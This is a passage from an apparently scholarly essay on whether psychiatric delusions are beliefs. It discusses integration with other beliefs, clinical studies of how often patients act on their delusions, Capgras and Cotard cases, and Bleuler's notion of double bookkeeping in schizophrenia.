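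The study also leaves open whether delusions are meant literally, because the origin of an idea does not determine what a person means by it. A woman who feels exposed because she is ashamed may come to think that there is literally a camera in the room. Ritunnano and colleagues mention people who looked for the hidden camera. Isla said that being a god had been "100% true" and "exactly what I was believing at the time", and that she had felt able to change what other people were thinking. She was recalling an earlier state, so her memory may not be exact, but people do not normally talk about a figure of speech this way.

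### The integration objection

In 2001 Gregory Currie and Jon Jureidini objected that delusions "fail, sometimes spectacularly, to be integrated with what the subject really does believe". They concluded that delusions are more plausibly imaginings, which do not have to agree with a person's beliefs. This objection is incompatible with Berrios's view that delusions are statements without content, since such statements cannot conflict with a person's beliefs.

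The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who said in a single interview that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. These statements cannot all be true, but we cannot tell from the contradiction alone which of them she failed to believe. If we pick the one about the hospital, it is presumably because we expect the cremation to fit her memories of the past four years and the hospital claim to fit very little. The objection then depends on how a statement connects with her other beliefs, not only on whether it contradicts them. Currie and Jureidini also assume, in the phrase "really does believe", that the delusion is not one of the person's beliefs, which is what they need to show.

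Elaborated delusions often connect with many of a person's other beliefs. The encyclopedia quotes the case of a woman with erotomania who was sure that a man loved her and was pursuing her. She believed that he had not come to her because enemies, including members of her family, classmates and neighbours, were keeping them apart. She also believed that he sent her proof of his love through car licence plates and the colour purple. Her reasoning was poor, but the delusion affected how she understood the people around her and much of what she saw.

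Some patients with Cotard delusion try to reconcile their belief that they are dead with the fact that they can walk and talk. López-Silva and colleagues report from Bortolotti's survey of clinical cases that these patients may say they can still do so because they are already in heaven.

### How much integration a belief needs

Under the strictest requirement, overall consistency, a state is a belief only if it is consistent with everything else the person believes. This would rule out many ordinary beliefs. For example, a man may believe, until someone points out the problem, that his train leaves at six, that the station is half an hour away, and that he will catch the train if he leaves home at a quarter to six.

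A more moderate requirement is that a belief must have inferential links to many other beliefs, meaning that the person reasons to and from it on a range of subjects. Bortolotti proposes a weaker requirement, that a belief must have inferential links to some of the person's other beliefs and mental states. The table shows how well several delusions meet each requirement, based on published descriptions.

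| Delusion | Consistent with all other beliefs | Links to many beliefs | Links to some beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne's alien conspiracy | Possibly, since nobody else could detect it | Yes | Yes |
| The woman with erotomania | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| LU's conviction that she was dead | No | Doubtful | Yes: she may have died of flu, and the hospital may be heaven |
| The Capgras patient who was kind to his wife's "double" | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes: his real wife was missing, and the police should know |
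| The woman whose dead husband was in hospital | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The weakest requirement is easy to meet, and even imagination can seem to meet it. For example, the reader of a ghost story may infer that the ghost came in through the wall. For a state to be a belief, it should be linked to the person's beliefs about the actual world, and not just to other parts of a story. LU's and the Capgras patient's delusions have such links. LU suggested an illness that she had actually had, and the Capgras patient wanted to go to a real police station, which a novelist would not do because a character had disappeared.

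The moderate requirement is harder to apply, because there is no obvious point at which "some" links become "many". The number we should expect also depends on what the belief is about. Someone can believe that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia and hardly ever infer anything from it. But a man's belief that his wife has disappeared ought to affect almost everything he thinks about his life, so a few links seem too few. The moderate requirement therefore gives the most reason to deny that circumscribed delusions are beliefs, and little reason to deny that elaborated ones are.

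### Why a delusion might stay isolated

Martin Davies and Andy Egan suggested in 2013 that patients adopt a delusion as a quick, automatic response to a strange experience. Because patients have not compared the delusion with the rest of what they know, it is likely to stay separate from their other beliefs. They then use the delusion in some situations and conflicting beliefs in others.

Their suggestion also bears on the Bayesian models of delusion. A perfect Bayesian reasoner who adopts the impostor explanation has already taken into account how improbable it was and should not count that improbability again. Only new evidence would be a reason to change their mind. But a patient who accepted the explanation without weighing its improbability still has good reason to do so.

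LU's case fits this account well, since her certainty weakened once her examiners made her consider the conflicting ideas together. The woman who spoke of her husband's cremation is harder to explain, because she expressed the conflicting ideas in the same interview and apparently kept both. The account also explains little about elaborated delusions, which are not isolated in this way. An anti-doxasticist could also reply that an isolated state may just as easily be an imagining as a belief.

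Rhodes and Gipps proposed in 2008 that delusions involve a change in the bedrock, the basic certainties that people normally share. Campbell thought that a delusion becomes a new certainty of this kind, or "hinge", but Rhodes and Gipps think that the patient has lost the ordinary ones, which allows ideas such as "I am setting the sun". If they are right, a delusion may seem badly integrated partly because listeners use their own certainties to decide what should follow from it. Sofia Jeppsson, a philosopher who has had delusions, described losing this bedrock and compared the experience to being in the grip of philosophical scepticism.

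Bortolotti (2011), in *Continuing commentary*, argues instead that most delusions are continuous with other irrational beliefs. Someone who knows enough about a patient's thoughts and feelings can at least partly understand the delusion and predict what the patient will do. According to Ohlhorst, Bortolotti also objects that Rhodes and Gipps cannot explain why delusions are so fixed. If nothing held a person's beliefs in place, we would expect the delusions to keep changing.

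Thomas Fuchs proposes that delusions form in two stages. First the patient's ordinary certainties break down, and then the patient restores order by adopting the delusion as a new certainty. This explains why the delusion is fixed, but it faces a problem that Bayne and Pacherie raised for Campbell. A basic certainty should affect most of what a person thinks, and circumscribed delusions do not. Ohlhorst replies that some certainties are purely personal, like Wittgenstein's certainty about his own name, and have limited consequences. This reply is less convincing for Capgras, because if a man's wife had been replaced, the consequences for him would be enormous.

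Rhodes and Gipps's proposal is more plausible for people whose whole experience has changed. Each of Ritunnano and colleagues' ten participants reported between 13 and 48 of 75 possible changes in how they experienced things like time, space and other people. Such changes could well undermine a person's basic certainties, although they are not the same as losing them. The proposal is less plausible for LU, who still knew that dead people do not move and had clearly lost only one shared certainty, that she was alive.

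## How often patients act on their delusions

For most of the twentieth century, psychiatrists thought patients rarely act on their delusions, which is roughly what an anti-doxasticist would predict. *The phenomenological correlates of acting on delusions* (Buchanan, 1996) quotes Eugen Bleuler, who wrote in 1924 that "the emperor and the pope help to manure the fields". Bleuler also said that patients who profess to be dogs do not bark. He allowed that people who feel persecuted sometimes complain and defend themselves, but thought they more often do nothing effective. Karl Jaspers took a similar view, and later textbooks mostly repeated it or ignored the question.

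These writers offered clinical impressions and hardly any figures. Even Bleuler had described a woman who refused milk because she thought someone had poisoned it. The British psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis wrote in 1941 that patients often fail to act on fleeting or long-standing delusions. He thought such inaction was unusual early in an illness, when a patient may go to the police or be driven to suicide. If Lewis was right, psychiatrists' impressions would depend on whether they worked mainly with long-stay patients or with new ones. In 1985 Pamela Taylor found that about a fifth of psychotic prisoners awaiting trial had been driven to offend by their symptoms, but prisoners are more likely than other patients to have acted on their delusions.

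### The London study

In *Acting on delusions. I*, Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) set out to collect the missing data on how often patients act on their delusions. Over seven months they checked every acute admission to the Bethlem Royal and Maudsley hospitals in London, and later to a third hospital, for adults with at least one delusion that did not simply match their mood. They found 98 such patients, of whom 83 took part. The others refused or had thoughts too disordered for an interview.

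Each patient chose the delusion that mattered most to them. An interviewer then used a new questionnaire, the Maudsley Assessment of Delusions Schedule, to ask how sure they were of it, how it made them feel, and what they had done because of it. The researchers counted avoidance as action, so a man who stayed indoors because of his imagined persecutors had acted on his delusion. This seems right, since a belief that the street is dangerous ought to keep a person off it.

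Sixty per cent of the patients (half, according to the paper's abstract) reported at least one action in the past month, and 20 per cent reported three or more. The most common actions were staying away from friends (36 per cent) and trying to stop whatever they thought was happening (35 per cent). A quarter had tried to protect themselves, 19 per cent had avoided eating or drinking something, and 18 per cent had hit someone.

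The researchers grouped the patients using latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by similar patterns of answers, and left avoidance out of this part of the study. According to Buchanan, 60 patients were in a group that had taken no action or only one. Another 14 had mainly defended themselves, for example by trying to escape, and nine had mainly been aggressive. These two active groups made up 28 per cent of the sample.

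Patients may forget what they did or be too embarrassed to mention it, so the researchers also interviewed people who knew them, usually close relatives. They found such an informant for 59 patients. The interviewer did not know what the patient had said and asked only about behaviour. Four clinicians, one of whom had also interviewed patients, then judged separately whether the behaviour was related to the patient's delusions. They saw a probable or definite link with the main delusion in 48 per cent of the patients, and with at least one delusion in 77 per cent.

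Patients and informants agreed no better than chance about who had acted. According to the informants, 7 of the 15 patients in the active groups had acted, as had 23 of the 44 others. One 22-year-old woman thought people were using occult powers to harm her, but said she had done nothing about it. Her parents reported that she had assaulted them, climbed out of a window to escape, and complained to the police about their diabolic powers. A 30-year-old woman who thought people in her neighbourhood were impostors said she had asked them who they really were and had looked for somewhere else to live. Her sister had noticed only that she bought food in certain shops and ate food for diabetics, although she was not diabetic.

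Wessely and colleagues suggest that the two methods measure different things. Patients have to explain their own behaviour while they are ill, and observers have to guess at reasons they cannot see. One man wore a green tie because he thought the IRA was watching him and the tie would protect him, but an observer who did not know this would have had no reason to connect the tie with a delusion. Another patient's main delusion was that thoughts entered his mind from spaces in the air. The panel could not think of any behaviour that would follow from this, so they counted him as not having acted on it, even though he had behaved oddly.

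Buchanan trusts the patients' own reports more, and there is good reason to be wary of the 77 per cent figure in particular. A panel that can choose from several delusions and a month of unusual behaviour may well find a match by chance. The researchers could have tested this by giving the panel one patient's delusions with another patient's behaviour. The self-reports have a little independent support, because patients who reported aggressive actions tended to be the ones informants had seen being violent.

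### Precautions

Many of the London patients' actions were what psychologists call safety behaviours, precautions of the kind that virtual-reality therapy encourages patients to drop. In a study of 100 patients with persecutory delusions, 96 had used safety behaviours in the past month. *Persecutory delusions*, a smaller study, found that all 25 of its patients had used them, most typically by avoiding situations. In *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety*, Freeman treats a mistaken perception of threat as central to these delusions. We would expect patients who believe they are in danger and want to be safe to take precautions.

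An anti-doxasticist could reply that fear can make people avoid things they don't believe are dangerous. Someone afraid of spiders may refuse to enter a garden shed while knowing that the spiders in it are harmless. This is a reasonable objection to counting general habits, such as staying at home, as evidence of belief. It is less convincing when the precaution depends on the details of the delusion. Fear might keep a man indoors, but it would not make him choose a green tie unless he also had some idea about the IRA and what the tie would do.

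The study of 100 patients found no association between safety behaviours and the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and social withdrawal, which could also explain why patients stay at home. Safety behaviours were associated with greater distress and with other ways of acting on the delusion.

### What counts as acting

In *Acting on delusions in patients suffering from schizophrenia*, Patel and colleagues (2019) used the Maudsley schedule with 77 patients and found that 51 (66 per cent) had acted on their delusions. About a third had tried to protect themselves, and 16 per cent had moved or left home. But the actions counted include losing one's temper, which about a quarter of the patients had done and which is as much an emotion as an action.

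The proportion of patients who act depends heavily on how much they have to do to be counted, as the table shows.

| Patients | What counted as acting | Proportion who had acted |
|---|---|---|
| 83 London inpatients | At least one action or avoidance in the past month, by the patient's account | 60% |
| The same 83 | Belonging to the mainly defensive or mainly aggressive group | 28% |
| 59 of them with an informant | Behaviour that the panel linked to the main delusion | 48% |
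| The same 59 | Behaviour that the panel linked to any delusion | 77% |
| 77 patients with schizophrenia | Any action on the Maudsley schedule | 66% |
| 100 patients with persecutory delusions | Any safety behaviour in the past month | 96% |

By any of these measures, patients like these act on their delusions too often for Bleuler's "rarely" to be right about them. But one action in a month is a low standard for a belief. On the functionalist view, a belief should influence action whenever it is relevant, and these studies did not count the occasions when a patient could have acted on the delusion and did not. A woman who writes to the police about her murderous neighbours and then goes to them for tea would count as having acted on her delusion, but an anti-doxasticist would treat the visit as evidence that she does not believe it. Bleuler's more careful remark, that persecuted patients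 may defend themselves but usually do nothing effective, could still be true of many of these patients.

### Which patients act

Buchanan, Reed and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on Delusions. II*, examined how the London patients who had acted on their delusions differed from those who had not. Buchanan's thesis gives the figures, counting only the two active groups as having acted. In these groups, 57 per cent had looked for evidence to confirm or refute the delusion, compared with 16 per cent of the other patients. The active patients were also more likely to say that the delusion frightened them (83 against 46 per cent) or made them anxious or unhappy. When the interviewer raised a hypothetical objection, 52 per cent of the active patients became less sure of the delusion, compared with 14 per cent of the others, most of whom ignored the objection.

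The active patients tended to fear what the delusion implied, investigate whether it was true, and become less sure of it when someone challenged it. People treat their beliefs this way, so these results support doxasticism about this group, though they are less useful for judging the larger group who did little. The results also fit Flores's view that delusions can respond to evidence.

The researchers compared 24 features, so some differences could have arisen by chance. The difference in looking for evidence remains statistically significant after a strict correction for this, but the difference in fear does not. The differences did not appear when the researchers used the informants' accounts to decide who had acted.

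Surprisingly, patients who had acted on their delusions were no more certain of them than patients who had not. One reason may be that certainty varied little, since 82 per cent of the patients were absolutely or almost certain. Buchanan also considers whether the way patients were selected biased the result. People with some doubts could be diagnosed with a full delusion if they had behaved as though they were convinced, which would have added unsure patients who had acted. But in Buchanan's experience the interviewers rarely, if ever, used this rule.

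A much larger American study also found no connection between conviction and action. Appelbaum and colleagues (1999), in *Dimensional Approach to Delusions*, interviewed 1,136 psychiatric inpatients aged 18 to 40 at three sites and identified 328 with definite or possible delusions. These patients' conviction was unrelated to what they had done because of the delusion in the two months before admission, or to what it had stopped them from doing. Acting on the delusion was instead associated with distress.

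Results also varied by type of delusion. Patients with grandiose or religious delusions had the greatest conviction, but those with grandiose delusions scored lower on action than other patients. Patients with persecutory delusions scored high on action, avoidance and distress. Delusions that an outside force controls one's body or mind were especially likely to stop people from doing things. The London panel also judged that patients had acted on persecutory delusions more often than on other kinds.

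The missing link between conviction and action is weak evidence against doxasticism, because how people act depends on what they want and what is at stake as well as on how sure they are. A man who is certain that he is the rightful king may be content just to know it, while a woman who only suspects that her soup is poisoned has a very good reason to leave it. Ordinary beliefs would have the same pattern of effects. It is harder to explain why some patients do nothing even when a great deal is at stake.

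### Violence and other dramatic actions

Some case reports describe extreme actions. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who thought that the Tories were persecuting him, shot and fatally wounded the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. In 1984 the psychiatrist David Ames described a man who shot himself while trying to remove a second head that he thought he had. Some people with Cotard delusion have stopped eating because they were convinced that they were dead. People do not normally risk their lives for something they merely imagine, so these cases are evidence against the view that delusions never guide action. However, they don't show how often delusions do so, because doctors are more likely to report a shooting than a patient's withdrawal from friends.

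In the London study, informants reported minor violence by 17 of the 59 patients before admission and serious violence by two. One of the two had driven his wife at dangerously high speed to make her confess to an affair. Patients whose behaviour the panel linked to their delusions were no more likely than the others to have been violent. Wessely and colleagues suspect that psychiatrists had overlooked most delusional action because they were paying attention to violence and disruption.

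Violence by people with delusions may also have other causes. *Threat Delusions Linked to Violence in First-Episode Psychosis*, in Psychiatric News, reports that 38 per cent of 458 patients from a deprived inner-city area had been violent in the year before they first contacted mental health services. That figure covers all violence, whether or not a delusion caused it.

Junginger, Levy and McGuire (1998), in *Delusions and Symptom-Consistent Violence*, tried to distinguish violence motivated by a delusion from violence that only coincided with one. They interviewed 54 delusional inpatients in Louisiana, 40 of whom described violence since the age of 18 that had coincided with a delusion. Two raters read the accounts and judged how likely it was that the delusion had motivated each incident. Their average rating was "probably not", but for 16 patients, about 30 per cent of those interviewed,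 they thought a delusion had probably or definitely motivated at least one incident.

The raters faced the same difficulty as the London panel. One woman had thrown dishes at her parents while she was convinced that her father was an alien and that her mother was trying to poison her. She did not explain why. Her delusions would explain the act, but people without such delusions also throw dishes at their parents.

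### Who ends up in the studies

The London and American studies recruited people who had just entered hospital. Acting on a delusion can lead to admission, so these studies could greatly overstate how often people with delusions act on them. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people with delusions act on them in a given month, and that hospitals admit 30 per cent of those who act, because their families or the police become alarmed, but only 5 per cent of the rest. Hospitals would then admit 60 people who had acted and 40 who had not. A survey of these patients would find that 60 per cent had acted on their delusions, although only 20 per cent of all people with delusions had.

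These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the true rate from hospital admissions alone. Wessely and colleagues think their own figures may be too low, because relatives do not see everything and some delusions do not suggest any particular behaviour. Even if they are right about the patients they studied, hospital patients may act on their delusions far more often than people with delusions who are not in hospital.

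A biased sample can still show that delusions are able to guide action, and that they do so in many patients, but not that they typically do. A doxasticist needs that stronger claim to reject the view that many delusions lack the causal role of beliefs.

### Capgras and Cotard

Persecution was the most common theme in most of these studies, whereas the philosophical debate is largely about Capgras and Cotard. The London study is a particularly poor guide to Cotard because it left out patients whose only delusions matched their mood, so it probably excluded many severely depressed people who say they are dead. It is also hard to say how someone who believes she is dead should act. She might stop eating or ask for a coffin, but if she thinks the dead can walk and talk, she might equally carry on as before.

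For Capgras, researchers have mainly counted aggression. Currell and colleagues found that 14 of their 34 patients thought the impostor meant harm. Six had been verbally hostile to the supposed impostor, and the records mentioned no physical violence by any patient. With a sample this small, the true rate of violence could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

Published cases are more alarming. The consumer publisher Bottom Line Inc cites a 2019 review of 255 Capgras cases in which 32 per cent of the patients had been aggressive in some way and 4 per cent had killed someone. In *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025) searched for reports of severe violence by people with Capgras and related delusions, and included only 16 cases, 13 of them Capgras. The most likely reason for the difference is that violent cases are published more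 often. Buchanan had already warned that doctors usually report Capgras only when violent behaviour draws their attention to it. One such report describes a 57-year-old woman who pointed a loaded gun at two meter readers because she thought one of them had been impersonating her.

The London records are therefore a better guide to how often Capgras patients are violent, but a patient can act on the delusion without being violent. A man who believes an impostor has replaced his wife might attack the impostor, but that would not bring her back. It would make more sense to question the impostor, go to the police or search for his wife. The husband who was kind to his wife's "double" did look for his real wife, and the woman who thought her neighbours were impostors said she had asked them who they were. Currell and colleagues did not count how many of their 34 patients had done anything of this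 kind.

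## How someone could believe a delusion and not act on it

A man with Capgras might say that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet calmly share a bed with the supposed impostor and neither look for his real wife nor report her missing. Inaction like his is the basis of an objection to doxasticism that Bortolotti (2010) calls powerful in *Double bookkeeping in delusions*. Doxasticists reply that he may believe what he says while something else stops him from acting on it.

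### The route from belief to action

No belief leads to action by itself. To search for his wife, the husband must also want her back, think that searching would help, and have the drive and the opportunity to do it. Any of these can be missing while the belief remains, and each absence would leave different signs.

| What he needs besides the belief | How it could fail | What we would then expect to see |
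|---|---|---|
| A desire to have his wife back | The marriage was unhappy, or he prefers the new woman | He says he is glad she has gone |
| A judgment that searching would help | He thinks she left willingly, or that the police are part of the plot | He gives this reason when someone asks |
| Motivation | Illness has taken away his drive | He neglects other things that matter to him too |
| Opportunity | He is on a locked ward | He starts to search once he can leave |

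In *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, Tumulty (2011) mentions a Capgras patient who felt grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute. If he thought she had planned the exchange, he had no reason to call the police, and his calm followed from the delusion.

Esmé Weijun Wang's account of Cotard delusion, which Porcher quotes, is similar. Wang was sure that she was dead, but she also thought she was in an afterlife that gave her a second chance to be kind, so it made sense to her to "play-act normalcy". Someone who saw her being sweet to telemarketers would not have known that she was acting on her delusion.

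In both cases another belief explains the behaviour. It is harder to explain why a patient does nothing when he seems to want his wife back and thinks the police could help.

### Bayne and Pacherie's excusing conditions

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of dispositions, but a person can have a disposition without showing it. In Tumulty's example, someone planning a friend's surprise party will not talk about it in front of the friend, but would happily tell anyone else. *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (Bayne and Pacherie, 2005) applies this idea to patients, arguing that we can credit a person with a belief despite untypical behaviour, as long as something unusual about the situation excuses it.

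One of their excuses is fear of hospital. The husband may want to call the police but expect them to send him to a psychiatric ward, or he may fear stigma. Tumulty accepts that such a fear can be a real excuse but doubts it would be enough by itself. A man who loves his wife and thinks someone has kidnapped her would surely risk a stay in hospital, unless he also thought he could not look for her from there. The excuse also fits poorly with a husband who freely tells his psychiatrist about the impostor, since that could easily keep him in hospital too. It also does not explain why he is affectionate to the supposed impostor when nobody is watching.

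Bayne and Pacherie also appeal to patients' altered perception and feeling. Each time the husband looks at his wife, he may take the missing response to her face as fresh confirmation of the delusion. If he comes to suspect other relatives, he may have nobody left he trusts to tell him who she is. This could excuse him for not reconsidering the delusion, but not for failing to search for his wife, because if he keeps getting what looks like proof that she has gone, he has more reason to look for her.

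They deny that emotional reactions are essential to any belief, rather than trying to excuse the husband's lack of alarm, and add that some people may feel an emotion without showing it. Porcher explains Tumulty's worry about this reply by counting dispositions. If a belief typically involves five, a patient who lacks one can still count as believing because of the other four. If the list is shortened to three, each remaining failure counts for more, so disregarding the husband's lack of alarm gives his failure to search more weight.

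Tumulty's main criticism is that Bayne and Pacherie do not distinguish blocked dispositions from missing ones. The party planner is still disposed to talk about the party, but someone who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may have lost the disposition to voice opinions. The vow explains the silence but does not show that the disposition remains. Similarly, if the husband's illness has removed his disposition to search, that explains why he stays at home, but he then lacks one of the dispositions that, for a dispositionalist, make up the belief that his wife has gone.

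### Bortolotti and Broome on motivation

Bortolotti and Broome (2012), in *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions*, propose that people often believe their delusions but fail to acquire or keep the motivation to act on them. The possible causes they suggest are avolition (a loss of drive that is one of the negative symptoms of schizophrenia), emotional disturbances, and surroundings that do not support acting on such a strange idea.

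Miyazono and Bortolotti describe in more detail how this could happen. The husband might decide to search but later lose track of the goal, or feel too little about it to act. He might doubt that he can find anyone. His friends will not help him search because they believe his wife is at home. Miyazono and Bortolotti also mention conflicting attitudes to the delusion and conviction that comes and goes. But these are changes in what the patient believes, so they do not show how someone could hold a steady belief without acting on it.

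If lost motivation stops patients from acting on their delusions, those with more negative symptoms should act on them less. The study of 100 patients with persecutory delusions found no such link, but this is only weak evidence against the proposal because the study looked at precautions. Many precautions consist of avoiding things, and a patient needs little drive to stay at home. Negative symptoms might increase avoidance while reducing more active precautions, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would look at actions that take effort, such as going to the police or moving house.

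The evidence for the proposal also comes mainly from schizophrenia. Miyazono and Bortolotti quote a remark by the psychologists Tony Stone and Andrew Young that a mismatch between beliefs and actions may be typical of delusions that follow brain injury. Brain injury can cause apathy too, but a doxasticist would have to show that the patients who fail to act are the apathetic ones. Comparing how a patient acts on his delusion with how he acts on his ordinary beliefs would also help. If the husband doesn't look for a lost wallet either, his failure to look for his wife is weak evidence about whether he believes she is missing. But if he searches the whole house for the wallet, general apathy is a poor explanation of why he doesn't look for her.

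Tumulty points out that some people with schizophrenia lack motivation because they have trouble seeing a goal as important or keeping it in mind. The husband may likewise do nothing because he cannot keep his wife's danger in mind long enough to see that she needs rescuing. Tumulty takes this to mean that he lacks some of the dispositions that make up the belief, so he would be unmotivated because he does not fully believe she is in danger. But the same difficulty could stop him from paying an electricity bill, and few people would conclude that he did not believe the bill was due.

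Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, objects that lost motivation can explain why patients do nothing, but not why they act against their delusions. Dutta's example is a patient who went out for ice cream despite saying that CIA agents were waiting outside to kill him. The objection works better for some actions than for others. Continuing to share a bed with the same woman is a habit, and a man without drive may find it easier than moving out. Bleuler's "emperor" and "pope" were patients in an institution and may have had little choice about their farm work. But the man who bought ice cream had to want it and go and get it, and a loss of drive would have kept him indoors. Lost motivation also doesn't explain why, in two studies Tumulty cites, 30 per cent of Capgras patients felt friendly towards the supposed impostor.

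### Could excuses turn any attitude into a belief?

If we allow enough excuses for inaction, even a daydream could count as a belief. For example, a clerk might daydream about being a famous singer but never book a concert hall. We could say he believes he is famous but is too shy, tired and afraid of ridicule to act on it.

Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, uses a stranger example to argue that a belief must have at least some of the usual effects in the person who holds it. Daiyu supposedly believes that most pearls are white. But she says that most are black, and she would not suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery. The only effects of her "belief" are that the left side of her body flushes when she talks on the telephone, and that she says "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel concludes that Daiyu does not believe that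 most pearls are white. His requirement conflicts with Miyazono and Bortolotti's comparison of delusions to failing kidneys.

The husband is much closer to an ordinary believer than Daiyu is, because he sincerely says that his wife has gone. Schwitzgebel does not think sincere assertion is enough for belief. Beliefs matter to us because they shape how people act, react and reason in general, and talking is only one part of that.

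Tumulty's distinction suggests a way to limit excuses for inaction. If something is only blocking a disposition, the person should act once the obstacle is gone. When the husband's apathy lifts, or when he learns that nobody will send him to hospital, he should start looking for his wife. If he doesn't, a doxasticist needs independent evidence of some other obstacle. Tumulty thinks it would be just as wrong to assume that every inactive patient has a good excuse as to assume that none does.

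Doxasticists may also need excuses for how patients reason. Tumulty points out that only one of the London patients explained away the interviewer's hypothetical objection in terms of the delusion, as a committed believer might, and finds it implausible that something prevented all the others from doing so. But some of the others became less sure, which is also a normal way for a believer to react. The patients who ignored the objection are a better example of the problem.

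Clutton (2018), in *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, drops the requirement that beliefs guide behaviour, so a failure to act needs no excuse. As López-Silva and colleagues explain this view, to believe something is to be disposed to assent to it mentally whenever one considers it. The husband then believes that his wife is missing if he inwardly agrees each time the thought comes up, whatever he does about it. The drawback is that knowing what he believes no longer helps us much to predict what he will do, and predicting what people will do is one of our main reasons for talking about beliefs.

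### Dutta's explicit and implicit beliefs

Dutta agrees that the husband believes his delusion but thinks he also has a belief that contradicts it. To explain why people form beliefs, Dutta borrows an example from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, in which a sick man has a 25 per cent chance of survival, or 45 per cent if he believes he will survive. The evidence is against this belief, but he has a practical reason to hold it. Emotions can also motivate beliefs. A young man in the early stages of schizophrenia who constantly feels uneasy may come to believe that the FBI is following him because this would explain the feeling.

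Dutta holds that all delusions have such non-evidential motives, and that this helps explain why they resist evidence. Dutta also holds that delusions, unlike the sick man's optimism, do more harm than good. Wang's case is hard to reconcile with this, since thinking she was dead made her more cheerful and generous. Dutta could reply that some other belief would have done her more good. It is also unclear what need a brain-injured man would meet by believing his wife has disappeared.

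The second part of the account is meant to explain why patients act against their delusions. Dutta calls a belief explicit if a person is disposed to endorse it and defend it in argument, and implicit if they treat it as true when they act without reflection. These are roles that a belief can play, not places in the brain. A zoo visitor facing a tiger behind glass can explain that there is no danger and still feel afraid. On this account, the husband explicitly believes that the woman is an impostor and implicitly believes that she is his wife. He argues for the first belief and acts on the second when he gets into bed. If he also held the delusion implicitly, he would shrink from her. If he held it only implicitly, he would insist that she was his wife but treat her as a stranger.

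This suggests that patients should contradict their delusions mainly when they act from habit or impulse, and less when they stop to think. A researcher could test this by giving the husband plenty of time to decide whether the woman should have his wife's bank card. If he hands it over after careful thought, implicit belief is not a good explanation. His failure to search is already a problem for that explanation, because he has had several weeks to reflect. Dutta could reply that an explicit belief only has to guide what people endorse and defend, not their considered actions. But then the delusion might affect little more than what the husband says, and the anti-doxasticist's original objection would apply again.

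Capgras raises another problem for the account. Patients' bodies respond to a relative's face much as to a stranger's, but the husband's habits are those of a man at home with his wife. Neither the bodily responses nor the habits involve reflection, so a single implicit belief cannot explain both. Dutta could say that bodily responses do not express beliefs, but the fear of a tiger behind glass seems to be much the same kind of response.

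The two parts of the account also fit together poorly. Dutta thinks that explicit beliefs are more sensitive to evidence than implicit ones, yet the husband's delusion is explicit, so it should be relatively easy to correct. Dutta describes how an emotional need could produce an implicit delusion, but leaves for future work how the delusion becomes explicit and how people recover from it. To account for the husband's case, Dutta would also have to explain how the ordinary belief about his wife came to guide his habits again while he kept defending the delusion.

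## Double bookkeeping and the sense of two realities in schizophrenia

Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020), in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, reported the case of the man who, despite the CIA agents, left his open hospital ward and walked to a kiosk for ice cream, apparently undisturbed. They think he lived in two realities that did not have to agree, one shared with everyone else and one containing the agents, rather than simply holding two conflicting beliefs.

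Eugen Bleuler named this phenomenon "double bookkeeping" in his 1911 book on schizophrenia. He warned doctors that a patient who has talked nonsense for years may still know the date and follow everything happening around them. Such patients, he wrote, know the real state of affairs as well as the "falsified one", and may answer from either or both. Stephensen (2023), in *Madness and its Double*, thinks Bleuler had in mind a business that keeps one true and one false set of accounts, although accountants use the term for a legitimate technique.

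One of Bleuler's patients mistook a doctor for a hated shoemaker and cursed him, but afterwards knew exactly what the doctor had been doing the whole time. Another made a rag doll that she took to be the child of her imaginary lover. When the lover went to Berlin, she wanted to send the child after him, but first she asked the police whether it would be illegal to send it as luggage instead of buying it a ticket. The first patient followed two versions of events at the same time, while the second mixed them together. Stephensen finds Bleuler inconsistent about whether patients can keep the two realities apart.

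Bleuler also remarked that none of his "generals" had ever tried to act according to his rank. He said this was true of patients living freely as well as those in institutions, so hospital routine cannot be the whole explanation.

Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia, has described feeling that her life was running "on two trains, their tracks side by side". One train carried her studies, her books and her family, and the other carried the increasingly frightening workings of her mind. She struggled to keep them from colliding.

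### A mismatch or an experience

Analytic philosophers mostly use "double bookkeeping" for a mismatch between what patients say and what they do. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* gives the example of a woman who claims to be the queen but does not behave like royalty. Bellaar (2016), in *Understanding Schizophrenia*, likewise defines it as a patient's failure to act as we would expect given the conviction. Psychiatrists in the phenomenological tradition, who study the structure of subjective experience, use the term for a lasting sense of living in two realities. Others can observe the mismatch but must rely on the patient to report this sense.

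Conviction and action can be mismatched without the experience of two realities. A man may say that his food is poisoned and eat it anyway because illness has left him too apathetic to do anything else. He lives in one reality, in which the food is poisoned. Some patients have the opposite mismatch and act on ideas they doubt. The psychologist Louis Sass quotes one who had strange fears about microwaves and a brand of baked goods. The patient had always had some doubt about these ideas, but had acted for long periods as if they were unquestionably true.

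In the ice-cream case, Parnas and colleagues report only a mismatch between what the man said and what he did, and they infer the second reality from it. He might instead have been resigned to dying, or have thought that the agents would not shoot him in front of witnesses. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how he experienced the situation.

### What the second reality might be

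Sass revived Bleuler's idea in the 1990s. According to Porcher's *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, Sass thinks that patients enter most of their thoughts in one book, which they check against the evidence as other people do. They enter delusions in another book, where the usual standards of evidence do not apply and thoughts lose their normal connections to action and emotion. The philosopher Philip Gerrans gives the example of a violent headache that prompts the thought "I have a brain tumour". If the person enters this thought in the ordinary book, they consider other causes, such as a blow to the head at boxing practice, and drop it. If they enter it in the delusional book, nothing commits them to revising it, so they keep it.

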